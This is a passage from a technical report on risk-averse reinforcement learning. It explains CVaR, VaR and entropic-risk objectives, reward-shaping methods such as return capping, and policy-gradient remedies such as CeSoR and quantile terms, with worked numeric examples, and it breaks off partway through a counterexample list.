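Godbout and Durand also show that a deterministic policy that sees only the state and the current risk level can't be optimal for every starting level. For example, the best actions at starting levels of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 are 2, 3 and 1, but the level in the first state is 0.5 in all three cases, so the policy can't choose a different action for each. A better algorithm for the same augmented state would not help. They recommend training a separate policy for each level of interest. They also describe Bäuerle and Ott's method as limited to one starting level, but that limitation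 isn't fundamental, because the method's inner problem does not involve α. Muni and colleagues compute policies for every level in a single run.

Anyone who has already trained a policy with the 2015 recursion can still estimate its true CVaR by running it many times and averaging the returns from the worst episodes. The value the recursion computes should not serve as a safety guarantee, because it can be higher than the true CVaR but never lower.

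### Why the split works for value at risk

VaR is less well behaved than CVaR in most ways, but it does allow an exact recursion over risk levels. If a policy has a VaR of at least z at level α, then, apart from borderline cases, the chance of a return below z is at most α. The agent can treat α as an allowance for failure and divide it among the next states. Hau and colleagues proved in 2023 that the best such division gives the VaR. For VaR, the agent chooses both the division and the actions, so both operations are maxima and can be swapped without changing the result.

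In the game, the highest VaR the agent can achieve at α = 0.3 is 12. To achieve it, the agent assigns its whole allowance for falling short to the bad start. That start happens half the time, so the agent can fall short in up to 60% of those cases. The gamble fails to yield 12 only half the time, which is within the allowance. After a good start the agent has no allowance left, but it can take the certain 5 points and finish with 15.

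Dividing the allowance directly requires the transition probabilities. Hau, Delage and colleagues (2024), in *Q-learning for Quantile MDPs*, found a form that doesn't:

q(s, α, a) = VaR_α[ R(s, a) + γ max over a′ of q(s′, u, a′) ]

Here u is a random level drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and the VaR is taken over both s′ and u. The random level works because the probability that the value from s′ at level u falls below a target equals the smallest chance of missing that target from s′. In the game's second state, the value is 5 for levels below a half and 12 for levels above it. Adding the first reward gives 5, 12, 15 or 22 with equal probability, so the VaR at α = 0.3 is 12, as before.

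An agent can learn these values from experience. In the simplest version, it raises its estimate by ηα when a sampled value is above the estimate and lowers it by η(1 − α) when the sample is below. The estimate settles where a fraction α of the samples lies below it. In practice, the algorithm stores an estimate for each level in a grid and uses a smoothed update.

As it acts, the agent tracks the return it still needs and looks up the lowest level at which the current state can provide it. In the game, it starts with a target of 12. If it first receives 0, it still needs 12, which requires a level of about a half, so it gambles. If it first receives 10, it needs only 2 more, which the certain 5 points provide at any level.

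The best VaR policy therefore depends on past rewards too, and it still takes no account of how bad the failures are.

### Entropic risk and entropic value at risk

Entropic risk is the easiest of these measures to handle over time. The exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials, so static and nested entropic risk are the same when there is no discounting. For the hundred small losses at β = 1, both equal −100 ln(0.9 + 0.1e), or about −15.9.

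Discounting complicates this slightly, because ERM_β(γG) = γ ERM_{βγ}(G). The exact recursion for the static measure is therefore

V_t(s) = max over a of ERM_{βγᵗ}[ R(s, a, s′) + γV_{t+1}(s′) ]

with an aversion that shrinks at every step. With γ = 0.99, it falls to 37% of its starting value after 100 steps. The best policy depends on the time as well as the state, but the agent still doesn't have to remember its rewards. A designer who keeps β constant in a discounted problem is optimising nested entropic risk instead, and the agent will be more cautious late in the episode than the static measure requires.

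For EVaR, a split over risk levels fails even more badly than it does for CVaR. Hau and colleagues found that an EVaR split published by other researchers in 2022 can give the wrong value even for a fixed policy. In their example, the return is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and α = 0.75. The true EVaR is about 0.14, but the split gives 0.33. They derived a corrected split that evaluates a fixed policy correctly, but like the split for CVaR, it can fail when the agent uses it to choose actions.

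EVaR doesn't need a split, because the earlier approach of solving the entropic problem for a range of β also works over many steps. It works for the same reason as Bäuerle and Ott's method, since we maximise over both the policy and β. Each entropic problem needs only the state and the time, so the state doesn't have to be augmented. For the hundred small losses at α = 0.1, static EVaR is about −17.0, which is a little more cautious than static CVaR but far from the nested value of −100.

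## Writing the caution into the reward signal

Robust sets, nested risk and the recursions over risk levels all need new algorithms. Keeping an ordinary risk-neutral algorithm and changing only its rewards would be more convenient. How far this can work depends mostly on what information the reward function uses.

### The price of a disaster

The simplest change is to subtract a large penalty K whenever a disaster happens. The agent still maximises an average, so if an action adds g points of ordinary reward on average but raises the probability of disaster by p, the agent takes it whenever g is greater than p × K. For the delivery robot, the icy path is worth 8 points if the robot stays upright, and the gravel path is worth 6. With a 1% chance of slipping on the ice, the robot switches to the gravel once the penalty for a slip exceeds 192 points.

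A large penalty doesn't rule out disasters. With a penalty of K = 10,000 points, an agent accepts a one-in-a-million chance of disaster for any gain above 0.01 points. If it accepts a million such chances, it has a 63% probability of at least one disaster. Discounting also weakens the penalty, so at γ = 0.99 a disaster 100 steps away counts for only 37% of K.

Geibel and Wysotzki (2005), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, object to representing disasters as penalties in the reward. In a chemical plant, the return corresponds to the yield, and they think it inappropriate to count an explosion against the yield when lives are at stake. They add that the designer can't tell from a penalty how likely a disaster is under the resulting policy.

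They therefore keep a separate account of risk, which they define as the probability ρ(s) that the agent ends in an error state when it starts from s. This probability is itself a value function. If an episode costs 1 when it ends in an error state and 0 otherwise, with no discounting, its average cost is the probability of an error. (García and Fernández print the formula with a discount factor γ, which makes the result too small for any γ below 1.) The agent then maximises

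ξV(s) − ρ(s)

where V(s) is the ordinary average return and ξ is a weight. Dividing by ξ gives V(s) − ρ(s)/ξ, so 1/ξ is again the price of a disaster. But the designer doesn't have to choose it. They choose a limit ω on the probability of an error, such as 1%, and the algorithm raises ξ until the risk exceeds that limit.

Geibel and Wysotzki call their algorithm heuristic, and it can miss the best policy within the risk limit. Suppose a fast policy earns 10 points with a 10% risk, a medium one earns 5 with a 6% risk, and a slow one earns 0 with no risk. The medium policy beats the slow one only when ξ is above 0.012, but the fast policy beats both once ξ is above 0.01, so the algorithm never chooses the medium policy. With a limit of 6%, it would choose the slow policy, although the medium one is also within the limit and earns more.

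They applied the method to a tank with random inflows that feeds a distillation column. The outflow had to stay close to a target, and the probability of the tank level or the concentrations going outside their limits could not exceed a set value. Unlike an earlier solution by other researchers, the learning algorithm does not need to assume linear dynamics or normally distributed inflows.

García and Fernández point out that an agent can learn ρ only by visiting error states repeatedly, and it can learn from a penalty only in the same way. This is a practical problem when disasters are rare. If an action leads to disaster once in 10,000 tries on average, about 37% of agents that try it 10,000 times never experience the disaster, so the size of K has no effect on what they learn.

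When the disaster does occur, a large penalty can dominate the estimate for a long time. With K = 10,000 and a learning rate of 0.1, one slip would lower the robot's estimate for the ice from 8 to about −993. It would take 66 safe crossings to bring the estimate back to within a point of 8, but a robot that always takes the path with the higher estimate would not cross the ice again.

### Giving bad surprises more weight

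Oliver Mihatsch and Ralph Neuneier left the rewards alone and changed one line of Q-learning. The ordinary update moves an estimate by η times δ, the gap between the new evidence and the old estimate, which is also called the temporal-difference error. Their 2002 version weights this error according to its sign:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η(1 − κ)δ if δ is positive

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η(1 + κ)δ if δ is negative

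The parameter κ lies between −1 and 1. At κ = 0 the rule is ordinary Q-learning, and at κ = 0.5 a bad surprise counts three times as much as a good one of the same size. Both lines add η(δ − κ|δ|), so the rule in effect subtracts κ times the size of every surprise. This may be why García and Fernández group it with methods that subtract a weighted risk from the return.

The estimate settles where the weighted good and bad surprises balance. For the delivery robot this gives:

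| κ | Ice | Gravel | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approaching −1 | 8 | 6 | Ice |
| 0 | 6.92 | 6 | Ice |
| 0.5 | 4.82 | 6 | Gravel |
| 0.9 | −9.39 | 6 | Gravel |
| Approaching 1 | −100 | 6 | Gravel |

The robot switches paths at κ ≈ 0.30. As κ approaches 1, the estimates approach Heger's worst case, and as it approaches −1, they approach the best possible outcome. At exactly κ = 1 an estimate could never rise, so it would have to start too high, as in Heger's algorithm. Unlike the β of entropic risk, κ doesn't depend on the units of reward, because rescaling the rewards rescales every surprise by the same factor.

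An ordinary agent would learn the values in the table if the odds of slipping were (1 + κ)/(1 − κ) times as high. At κ = 0.5, this turns a 1% chance into 2.9%. A later paper with the same title, *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, applies a family of utility functions to the temporal-difference error, which in effect transforms both the rewards and the transition probabilities. With suitable functions, the agents reproduce features of human choice, such as different attitudes to gains and losses.

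Mihatsch and Neuneier proved that their estimates converge with probability 1 under the usual conditions for Q-learning. The limit is a nested measure of risk, because the rule applies κ again at every step. Geibel and Wysotzki complain that nobody can express κ's effect on the value function explicitly. The effect is easy to work out for one step with two outcomes, as above, but it accumulates over an episode. For the hundred small losses in the previous section, κ = 0.5 gives a value of −25, compared with an average of −10 and a static CVaR of −15.5 at α = 0.1.

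García and Fernández make three objections to how both pairs of researchers distort values. One is that conservative updates may make the policy too pessimistic, and the hundred small losses show how this can happen with κ.

Another criticism is that the distortion hides the true long-term value of an action. This is a fair criticism of Mihatsch and Neuneier's method. At κ = 0.9, the robot's table contains −9.39 for a path with an average return of 6.92, so an engineer could not use the table to predict performance. The criticism applies much less to Geibel and Wysotzki's method, which defines V and ρ as separate functions and combines them only to choose actions.

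The remaining objection is that the worst event may have a high long-term value but fatal short-term consequences. This seems to describe a reward function that lets the agent keep receiving reward after a disaster. Weighting surprises wouldn't help there, because the disaster wouldn't be a bad surprise. Geibel and Wysotzki's method avoids the problem if the designer has listed the right error states, because those states end the episode and count separately from the reward.

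### What an ordinary reward function cannot express

A more general approach comes from utility theory. An agent that maximises the average of f(G) is risk-averse if f is a concave function, such as the exponential utility. The designer could then look for a new reward function whose return is f(G) in every episode, and train an ordinary algorithm on it. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove that no Markovian reward function, meaning one that depends only on the current state and action, has this property.

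Their theorem concerns two Markovian reward functions, R₁ and R₂, with the same states, the same actions and the same discount factor γ of at least 0.5. Suppose their returns rank all infinite trajectories in the same order, so that G₁(w) ≤ G₁(w′) exactly when G₂(w) ≤ G₂(w′). Then there are constants a and b, with b > 0, such that

G₁(w) = b G₂(w) + a for every trajectory w

The new reward can therefore change only the return's units and zero point. Neither affects which policy has the higher average return, so an agent trained on R₂ would still be risk-neutral. Skalse and Abate conclude that no Markovian reward can produce exponential, logarithmic, power or quadratic utility.

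For example, suppose γ = 0.5 and three state-action pairs earn 0, 1 and 2 points. An agent that earns 2 once and then 0 forever has a return of 2. An agent that earns 1 forever also has a return of 2, because 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2. The new reward must preserve this tie, so its value for the middle pair must be halfway between its values for the other two. A strictly concave transformation would break the tie by putting the middle value higher than that.

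The general proof extends this idea:

1. For each state-action pair, add up the discount factors of the steps at which it occurs. These weights always sum to 1/(1 − γ), and the return is the sum of each pair's reward times its weight, so it is a linear function of the weights.
2. Consider trajectories that use only two pairs. If γ is at least 0.5, some ordering of the two gives every possible division of the total weight, much as strings of binary digits give every number between 0 and 1.
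3. Trajectories of this kind produce enough ties to fix the direction in which a linear function increases. Since R₁ and R₂ must agree on every tie and on the order, their returns can differ only by a positive factor and a constant.

Skalse and Abate don't know whether the condition on γ is necessary, but it excludes few practical cases, since γ is typically 0.9 or more.

The theorem still allows ordinary rewards to lead to a cautious policy in some cases. If a policy is deterministic and depends only on the current state, a designer can make it optimal by giving a reward of 0 for the actions it takes and −1 for all others, but the designer would need to know the policy already. Skalse and Abate focus on the ranking of all policies because training in a complex environment seldom finds the best one, so the reward also has to rank imperfect policies correctly.

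They prove a related result about agents with several reward functions. A single reward function can replace these only if the objective amounts to a fixed weighting of their average returns. An objective that first requires one average to reach a threshold and then maximises another doesn't qualify, except in degenerate cases. A designer can therefore write a fixed penalty for disasters into the reward, but generally not a limit like Geibel and Wysotzki's ω.

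The theorem also covers every sequence of states and actions, including those impossible in the environment. Skalse and Abate give the example of a tree-shaped environment, where each state can be reached by only one path. The state then determines all the past rewards, so a reward function can produce any f(G). They don't consider this a practical solution, because the designer would need detailed knowledge of the environment and the reward would stop working in a different one.

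Adding the running total of rewards to the state has the same benefit without requiring a map. After each step the agent receives a modified reward of f(new total) − f(old total), and over an episode these modified rewards add up to f(G) − f(0). The modified reward is Markovian on the augmented state. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because most sequences of augmented states are impossible. For example, a total of 4 cannot become 90 after a reward of 3.

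### Paying the agent only up to a threshold

For CVaR, the right function is a cap, f(G) = min(G, c). The capped return equals c − max(c − G, 0), so maximising its average is the same as minimising the average shortfall below c, as in Bäuerle and Ott's construction. Their version gives the agent a reward only at the end, whereas using the differences between successive capped totals gives it a reward at every step.

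Two recent papers use this idea. Mead, Costen and colleagues (2025), in *Return Capping*, keep the running total Rₜ and pay

min(Rₜ, c) − min(Rₜ₋₁, c)

Muni and colleagues keep the amount b that the agent still needs to reach the threshold. In this report's notation, their reward is

max(b, 0) − max(b − r, 0)

which is the amount by which the latest reward r reduces the shortfall. Suppose the threshold is 5, there is no discounting, and an episode brings rewards of 4, 3 and −4:

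| Original reward | Running total | Capped total | Still needed, before | Still needed, after | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| 3 | 7 | 5 | 1 | −2 | 1 |
| −4 | 3 | 3 | −2 | 2 | −2 |

Both formulas give new rewards of 4, 1 and −2, which add up to the capped return of 3. The second reward shrinks from 3 to 1 because its first point is enough to reach the threshold. The loss shrinks from 4 to 2 because the surplus offsets half of it.

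Muni and colleagues describe return capping as heuristic, but its rewards differ from theirs only when rewards are discounted. Mead and colleagues train with γ = 0.99 but calculate the running total without discounting, so the discounted sum of their rewards only approximates the capped return. At γ = 0.9, the episode above has a discounted return of 3.46. Muni and colleagues' rewards add up to exactly that, while the rewards from return capping add up to 3.28.

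Luo and Delage describe a third scheme, by Kim and Min, which learns to predict the probability that an episode will finish in the tail. It multiplies each reward by that probability, so rewards become small in episodes likely to end well.

### Return capping: finding the right threshold

Mead and colleagues prove that maximising the average capped return gives the best CVaR policy if the cap, c, equals that policy's VaR. For any policy, the worst α fraction of episodes contributes at most α times the best achievable CVaR to the average capped return, and the remaining episodes contribute at most (1 − α)c. The best CVaR policy reaches both limits, so any policy that maximises the average capped return must reach them too, and therefore also has the best CVaR.

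The designer doesn't know this VaR in advance, so the algorithm moves the cap a little towards the current policy's VaR after every update and never lets it fall below a chosen floor. The CVaR of any known policy is a safe floor, because it can't exceed the best policy's CVaR, which can't exceed the best policy's VaR. An easy choice is the CVaR of doing nothing.

However, a wrong cap can keep the agent on the policy that produced it. In the game from the previous section, the agent receives 0 or 10 points and then chooses between a certain 5 and a gamble on 0 or 12. At α = 0.45, the best plan gambles after a bad start and has a CVaR of 5.33. An agent that always takes the certain 5 has a VaR of 5, so its cap moves to 5. Under that cap, the gamble after a bad start is worth only 2.5 on average, so the agent keeps taking the certain 5. The cap would have to exceed 10 for the gamble to look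 better, but a floor based on a known policy's CVaR can't be higher than 5.33.

Mead and colleagues tested return capping with PPO, a widely used policy-gradient algorithm. They compared it with two methods that learn only from the worst α fraction of episodes (see "Training neural-network agents on their worst episodes"): the standard CVaR policy gradient and a version of PPO that they call CVaR-PPO.

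The clearest result came from a maze with continuous positions, at α = 0.05. The agent loses 1 point per step and gains 16 for reaching the goal. The short route passes a guard post that is occupied 20% of the time, in which case the agent loses 32 points on average. All six return-capping runs learned to take the long route. Of the six CVaR-PPO runs, two learned the long route, one took the short route and three never learned to reach the goal. None of the standard policy-gradient runs reached the goal. With so few runs, chance alone would produce a gap at least as wide as six against two about 6% of the time.

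In a simpler maze, both return capping and CVaR-PPO found the safe route, but return capping needed about half as many steps of experience. On a road network, the two performed similarly in most runs, though two of the eight CVaR-PPO runs never learned to reach the goal. Mead and colleagues left those two runs out of their main plot and included them in an appendix.

In a betting game, the agent starts with 16 tokens and makes six bets, each with an 80% chance of winning. Betting everything each time gives the highest average final total, about 268 tokens, but loses everything in 74% of games. At α = 0.2, the standard policy gradient learned to bet almost nothing and had a CVaR close to zero. Return capping did better than both other methods.

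The last test was a simulated moon landing at α = 0.2. Landing on the right adds a random bonus with a mean of 70 points and a standard deviation of 100. This bonus averages about −70 in the worst fifth of cases, so a cautious agent should land on the left. CVaR-PPO learned to land there but remained too conservative to improve further, whereas return capping learned to land well.

These results depended on the floor set for the cap. In the continuous maze, a floor at the theoretically correct cap, −3.7, worked worse than one based on the value of doing nothing, −151. Mead and colleagues think a high cap drew the agent towards the short route before it had discovered the long one. With a low cap, the length of the route made no difference at first, so the agent explored more. In the moon-landing task, a low floor gave inconsistent results, so they used the CVaR of a risk-neutral policy instead,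 which took another 400,000 steps to train. The equivalence proof guarantees that the best policy under the correct cap also has the best CVaR, but not that training will find that policy.

It is also unclear how much information about the past the trained policies receive. Mead and colleagues write that they add the running total to the state, but Luo and Delage list return capping among methods whose policies use only the ordinary state. A policy that uses only the ordinary state could not follow the best plan in the game above, whatever its rewards.

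### A Bellman equation that works from any starting values

Muni and colleagues avoid the search for a single cap by solving the problem for all thresholds together. Their Bellman equation is

v(s, b) = max over a of { max(b, 0) − max(b − r, 0) + γ E[ v(s′, (b − r)/γ) ] }

The new equation is Bäuerle and Ott's with the new reward added. As with the ordinary Bellman equation, each round of backups multiplies the largest error in the values by at most γ, a property called contraction. Muni and colleagues prove that the backups therefore converge to the correct values from any bounded starting values, including the table of zeros that the older equation never changes. If the starting values are wrong by up to 100 and γ = 0.99, 688 rounds bring them to within 0.1 of the correct values.

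The correct values are now bounded too. The old value was minus the average shortfall, which falls without limit as b grows. The new value adds back the initial shortfall, so it measures how much of that shortfall the agent can expect to remove. If rewards lie between −1 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the new value is never more than 100. At b = 100 or above, every extra point of return reduces the shortfall, so the value equals the best ordinary average return. The value is 0 when b is −100 or below, because no return can be lower than b. A table therefore only has to cover thresholds between −100 and 100.

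The same equation gives a version of Q-learning in which a single step in the environment updates the estimates for every threshold b, because once the agent has observed a reward, it can calculate how each threshold would have changed. The estimates converge with probability 1 to the solution for the chosen grid of thresholds if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and the learning rate falls at a suitable speed. The bound on the error in CVaR is proportional to the grid spacing divided by α, so smaller, more cautious values of α need a finer grid for the same bound.

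Muni and colleagues tested the exact method and Q-learning on a grid where a robot has to reach a goal. The robot loses 1 point for each step and 10 for entering a crater, and it sometimes moves in an unintended direction. They used 5,000 thresholds, repeated each method with 10 random seeds, and ran every policy 10,000 times, at levels from α = 0.01 to α = 1.

As α fell, the robot entered fewer craters and its worst returns improved. At low α, both methods achieved a better CVaR than the risk-neutral policy. Their results agreed closely except at α between 0.5 and 0.6, where the robot began to favor a longer, safer route and the results from Q-learning varied more. Q-learning converged within 50,000 training iterations. Because of discounting, a crater late in the journey reduces the return less than one near the start, so even a cautious robot does less to avoid later craters.

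All these experiments used tables. The error bounds for the grid also require rewards that are all non-positive or all non-negative, though a designer can meet this requirement by subtracting a constant from every reward. Muni and colleagues expect neural networks to make the grid and the sign restriction unnecessary, but they haven't tested this.

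## Training neural-network agents on their worst episodes

Most exact methods for static CVaR store their values in tables, which is impossible when an agent sees camera images or controls a robot with many joints. Neural networks can handle such tasks. A common way to train them to avoid bad outcomes is a policy gradient that learns only from the worst episodes in each batch. This method is simple to program, but in some easy tasks it stops learning long before it finds a good policy.

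### The CVaR policy gradient, step by step

Tamar, Glassner and Mannor (2014), in *Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling*, derived the method. Each update has four steps:

1. Run N episodes with the current policy and record their returns.
2. Sort the returns from lowest to highest. The return in position αN, rounded up, is the batch's α-quantile, q.
3. Give each episode whose return G is at or below q the weight G − q. Ignore the rest.
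4. Change the policy's parameters in the direction

(1/αN) Σ (G − q) Σ ∇ log π(a | s)

The outer sum covers the episodes at or below q, and the inner sum covers the steps in each. The term ∇ log π(a | s) is the change in the parameters that makes action a more likely in state s. Since no weight is above zero, the update only works by making actions less likely, most strongly those from the worst episodes. Other actions become more likely because the probabilities must add up to 1.

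Suppose the delivery robot picks a path at random. Its return is 8 on the ice, −100 if it slips there, and 6 on the gravel. It runs ten episodes, five on each path, and learns with α = 0.2, so q is the second-lowest return:

| Slips in the batch | Two lowest returns | q | Effect of the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 and 6 | 6 | None |
| 1 | −100 and 6 | 6 | Ice becomes less likely |
| 2 | −100 and −100 | −100 | None |

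If a batch contains one slip, the episode with the slip has a weight of −106 and all the gravel episodes have a weight of 0. If a single parameter sets the log-odds of choosing the ice, an update with a learning rate of 0.01 lowers the probability of that choice from 50% to about 43%. But the chance of slipping on the ice is 1%, so about 95% of batches contain no slip and leave the policy unchanged. A batch with two slips also has no effect, because both of the worst returns equal q.

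A policy gradient computed from the worst episodes has to subtract q from each return, because changing the policy also changes which episodes belong to the tail. Tamar and colleagues show that without this subtraction, the error in the gradient can be arbitrarily large. If every return were positive, leaving it out would make the actions in the worst episodes more likely.

The estimate is still biased, because q comes from a finite sample, but the bias shrinks at least as fast as 1/√N. Tamar and colleagues prove that the algorithm converges to a local optimum if the batches grow during training and returns vary continuously. The algorithm needs only sampled episodes, not transition probabilities, so it can also train language models (see "Fine-tuning language models against their worst outputs").

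They tested it on Tetris, with α = 0.05 and 1,000 games per update. Clearing one, two, three or four lines at once scored 1, 4, 8 or 16 points, so waiting for a big clearance could score more. Compared with a risk-neutral agent that started from the same partly trained policy, the cautious agent had a lower average score but a higher CVaR. The agents differed most in how they handled wells, which are narrow gaps between filled columns. Filling a well can score many points, but the pile is higher until then, and the cautious agent was less likely to create deep wells.

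### Three faults of the method

The method's most obvious fault is that it wastes most of its data. At α = 0.05, 95% of the episodes have no effect on the policy, and the episode at the quantile has no effect either, because its weight is zero. With 20 episodes per update, the lowest return would be the quantile, so the agent would learn nothing.

The other two faults appear in the guarded maze, which Mead and colleagues later used to test return capping (see "Writing the caution into the reward signal"). In *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues trained an agent in this maze with the standard CVaR gradient at α = 0.05. At first, about 70% of its episodes reached the goal by the short route past the guard and about 10% by the long, safe route. As the agent learned to avoid the guard, the long route's share rose to as much as 50%. But these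 long-route successes were never among the worst 5% of episodes, so the algorithm never reinforced them, a fault Greenberg and colleagues call "blindness to success".

An agent that ignores its successes can still learn what to avoid, as long as some of its bad episodes are worse than others. In the maze, total step penalties are capped at 32 points, so every episode that reaches neither the guard nor the goal returns exactly −32. After about ten updates, the worst 5% consisted entirely of such episodes, so each one had zero weight in the gradient and the gradient itself was zero.

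Greenberg and colleagues prove that this kind of plateau is hard to leave. Suppose the lowest returns are all equal and make up a fraction f of episodes, where f is greater than α. The chance that the algorithm sees anything better within n updates is at most

n × exp(−2N(f − α)²)

With α = 0.05, f = 0.25, 400 episodes per update and a million updates, the bound is about one in 80 million. For a narrower plateau the bound can be useless, because it is above 1 when f is less than about 0.18 and the other settings stay the same.

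Larger batches make escape less likely, because the agent escapes only if a batch happens to contain too few of the lowest returns to fill the tail. Starting from a trained risk-neutral policy doesn't help in the maze either, because that policy already favours the short route.

### Relaxing the risk level and oversampling hard conditions

Greenberg and colleagues' remedy, CeSoR, has two parts. The first is a risk level that starts at 1, where the agent learns from every episode, and falls linearly to α over the first 80% of training. With α = 0.05 and 250 updates, the risk level is 0.525 after 100 updates and reaches 0.05 after 200.

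Relaxing the risk level wasn't enough on its own. When Greenberg and colleagues did only this, the agent tried the long route but learned the short one, which has the better average return. By the time the risk level had fallen, the agent no longer tried the long route and so could not learn it.

The second part therefore makes hard conditions more common during training. In the maze, the conditions are whether a guard is present and how much the guard charges. After each batch, the cross-entropy method finds the conditions in the episodes with the lowest returns and shifts the sampling towards them. A fifth of the episodes still use the original conditions, in case different ones become dangerous as the policy changes.

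The algorithm reweights episodes to correct for the oversampling. If guards appear in 40% of episodes instead of 20%, a guarded episode counts half as much and an unguarded one counts 1.33 times as much. Exact weights would leave the average update unchanged, so it is unclear why oversampling should add any caution. Part of the reason may be that the experiments limited the weights to between 0.2 and 5, which would give very expensive guards more influence than an exact correction would. The updates are also less noisy when more of the data comes from the tail.

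In the maze, the combination worked far better than the standard gradient:

| Agent | Average return | CVaR at α = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral policy gradient | 4 | −63 |
| Standard CVaR gradient | −32 | −32 |
| CeSoR | 2 | −7 |

The middle agent had a much better CVaR than the risk-neutral agent, although it never reached the goal. CeSoR took the long route and gave up only 2 points of average return. With oversampling but without the relaxed risk level, the agent still did not learn from successful episodes.

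In a driving simulation at α = 0.01, the agent had to follow an erratic driver closely for 30 seconds without colliding. The leader chose an action 20 times per episode and braked hard with probability 0.002 each time, so about 4% of episodes contained an emergency stop. The risk-neutral agent sometimes crashed, while the agent trained with the standard CVaR gradient stayed too far back and had an even worse CVaR. The CeSoR agent kept a moderate distance, accelerated and braked less often, and avoided the rare accidents. Its CVaR cost was 28% lower than that of the other agents.

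In the third test, agents rented servers to handle user requests, again at α = 0.01. A sudden peak in demand arrived about once in 72 one-hour episodes. The risk-neutral agent normally ran four servers and added more during a peak. The standard CVaR agent ran eight all the time. CeSoR ran five and added more when necessary. Its CVaR cost was 44% lower than the risk-neutral agent's and 17% lower than the standard CVaR agent's, while its average cost was only 7% above the risk-neutral agent's.

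The method requires some control over the training conditions. A designer with a simulator can change how often the lead vehicle brakes, and someone collecting real driving data can choose the hours and roads. But the designer has to decide which conditions to vary, and oversampling cannot help with a danger that none of those conditions affects.

### Mixing in a risk-neutral policy

Many tasks call for caution only in certain places. A driver on an empty motorway can drive in the same way whether or not they are risk-averse. Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization for Improving Sample Efficiency of CVaR Optimization*, use this to build a cautious policy from two parts:

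π(a | s) = w(s) π′(a | s) + (1 − w(s)) πₙ(a | s)

Here πₙ is a risk-neutral policy, π′ is an adjustable one, and w(s) is the probability of using π′ in state s. The CVaR gradient trains π′ and w. The risk-neutral policy learns from every stored episode, including the successful ones. It leads the agent to high rewards early on, so the worst returns are less likely to be all the same.

Their first test was a small maze at α = 0.1. The shortest path crosses a cell with a very noisy reward, and a slightly longer path avoids it. The two paths require different actions almost only at the start, and after training w was high near the start and fell as the agent moved away. Training with the standard CVaR gradient did not produce a reasonable policy because the gradient vanished. However, the mixture had a considerable advantage in this test because it began with an optimal risk-neutral policy.

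In the other tests, the agent also had to learn the risk-neutral part. On a simulated moon landing, it earned about as much as a risk-neutral agent but landed more often on the left, away from a noisy reward on the right. On two simulated walking robots, a cheetah and an ant, it moved away from a region with noisy rewards, while an agent trained with the standard CVaR gradient stayed close to the starting point.

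These tests are less demanding than they look because the noise in the landing and robot tasks averaged zero, so an agent could avoid it without lowering its average return. These tasks show that an agent can choose the less variable of two options with the same average return, but not that it makes a sensible trade-off between risk and average return. Luo and Delage dropped the two walking robots from their own tests because a policy could earn a high return while wandering near the start, which made it hard to tell whether an agent was cautious.

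A mixture also makes little sense when caution affects nearly every action. Plugging in an already trained risk-neutral network isn't a reliable shortcut either. Luo and colleagues found that this often led to a worse cautious policy than training both parts together.

### Adding a quantile term

CVaR is the average of the VaRs at all levels up to α, and VaR has an exact recursion that can learn from every step of every episode (see "Measuring risk over the whole episode or at every step"). Luo and Delage combine the two by maximising

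(1 − ω) CVaR_α(G) + ω × average of VaR_u(G) over u from 0 to α

Both terms equal the same number, so the weight ω affects only how the algorithm estimates the direction of improvement, not the agent's objective. The first term uses the CVaR gradient, and the second uses a neural network that predicts the quantiles of the return from each state.

For the second term, each episode starts with a random level between 0 and α, and the algorithm adjusts the level as rewards arrive. In the simplest version, an action's score is the current level minus the probability that its outcome falls below the predicted quantile. Suppose the delivery robot's level is 0.05 and the predicted quantile is 6. The outcome on gravel is never below 6, so gravel scores 0.05. The outcome on ice is below 6 1% of the time, so ice scores 0.04. If the network has learned about slips from earlier batches, the update therefore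 favours gravel even when the current batch contains no slip and the CVaR gradient is zero.

Like VaR itself, this score ignores the size of the loss, but the CVaR term accounts for it.

Luo and Delage ran each method with 10 random seeds. In a version of the small maze, their agent quickly settled on the safer path. Return capping earned high returns but took the safer path in only some runs. On the moon landing at α = 0.2, only their agent came close to landing on the left every time, and it had the best CVaR. The mixture policy improved only slightly on the standard CVaR gradient. A third task was to balance a pole on a moving cart while staying away from a region with noisy rewards. The standard CVaR gradient was cautious but slow to learn, and return capping learned faster but did not reliably avoid the noise. The quantile method did well at both learning quickly and avoiding the noise.

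The comparison probably put the standard gradient at a disadvantage, because each update used only 20 episodes. Under Tamar and colleagues' formula, only the worst of the 20 can have a non-zero weight when α = 0.1. Greenberg and colleagues used 400 episodes per update, but the standard gradient still failed in their maze.

The quantile method needs neither control over the environment nor a risk-neutral policy. But Luo and Delage don't know whether its updates converge to the best policy from every starting point. They suggest reducing ω to zero during training, which leaves the ordinary CVaR gradient and its guarantees.

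### Agents that learn the whole distribution of returns

Distributional reinforcement learning offers another way to use all the data. Instead of one average Q(s, a), the agent learns the distribution of the return after each action, written Z(s, a). It satisfies

Z(s, a) = R + γZ(S′, A′)

where the two sides have the same distribution, and S′ and A′ are the next state and action. In 2018 Will Dabney and colleagues published two widely used versions. The first, based on quantile regression, predicts the return at a fixed set of evenly spaced levels. The second, called an implicit quantile network, takes the level as an input, so it can predict the return at any level.

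With 200 evenly spaced quantiles and α = 0.1, CVaR is then the average of the lowest 20. On the ice, a correctly trained network would predict −100 for the lowest two and 8 for the other 18, which gives the correct value of −2.8. With only ten quantiles, the lowest represents the 5% level, where the return is 8. The prediction would miss the 1% chance of slipping, and the ice would seem to have a CVaR of 8.

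Dabney and colleagues proposed making an agent cautious by having it choose the action with the highest CVaR in each state, both when acting and when learning. Others adopted this method, but *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Policies* (Lim and Malik, 2022) showed that in general it optimises neither static nor nested CVaR.

Their counterexamples are easy to put into numbers. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of receiving 100 points immediately, which ends the episode. Otherwise it chooses between a certain 10 points and a gamble that pays 0 or 100 with equal probability. At α = 0.4, the policies compare as follows:

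- If the agent always takes the 10 points, its worst 40% of episodes all return 10, so its static CVaR is 10.
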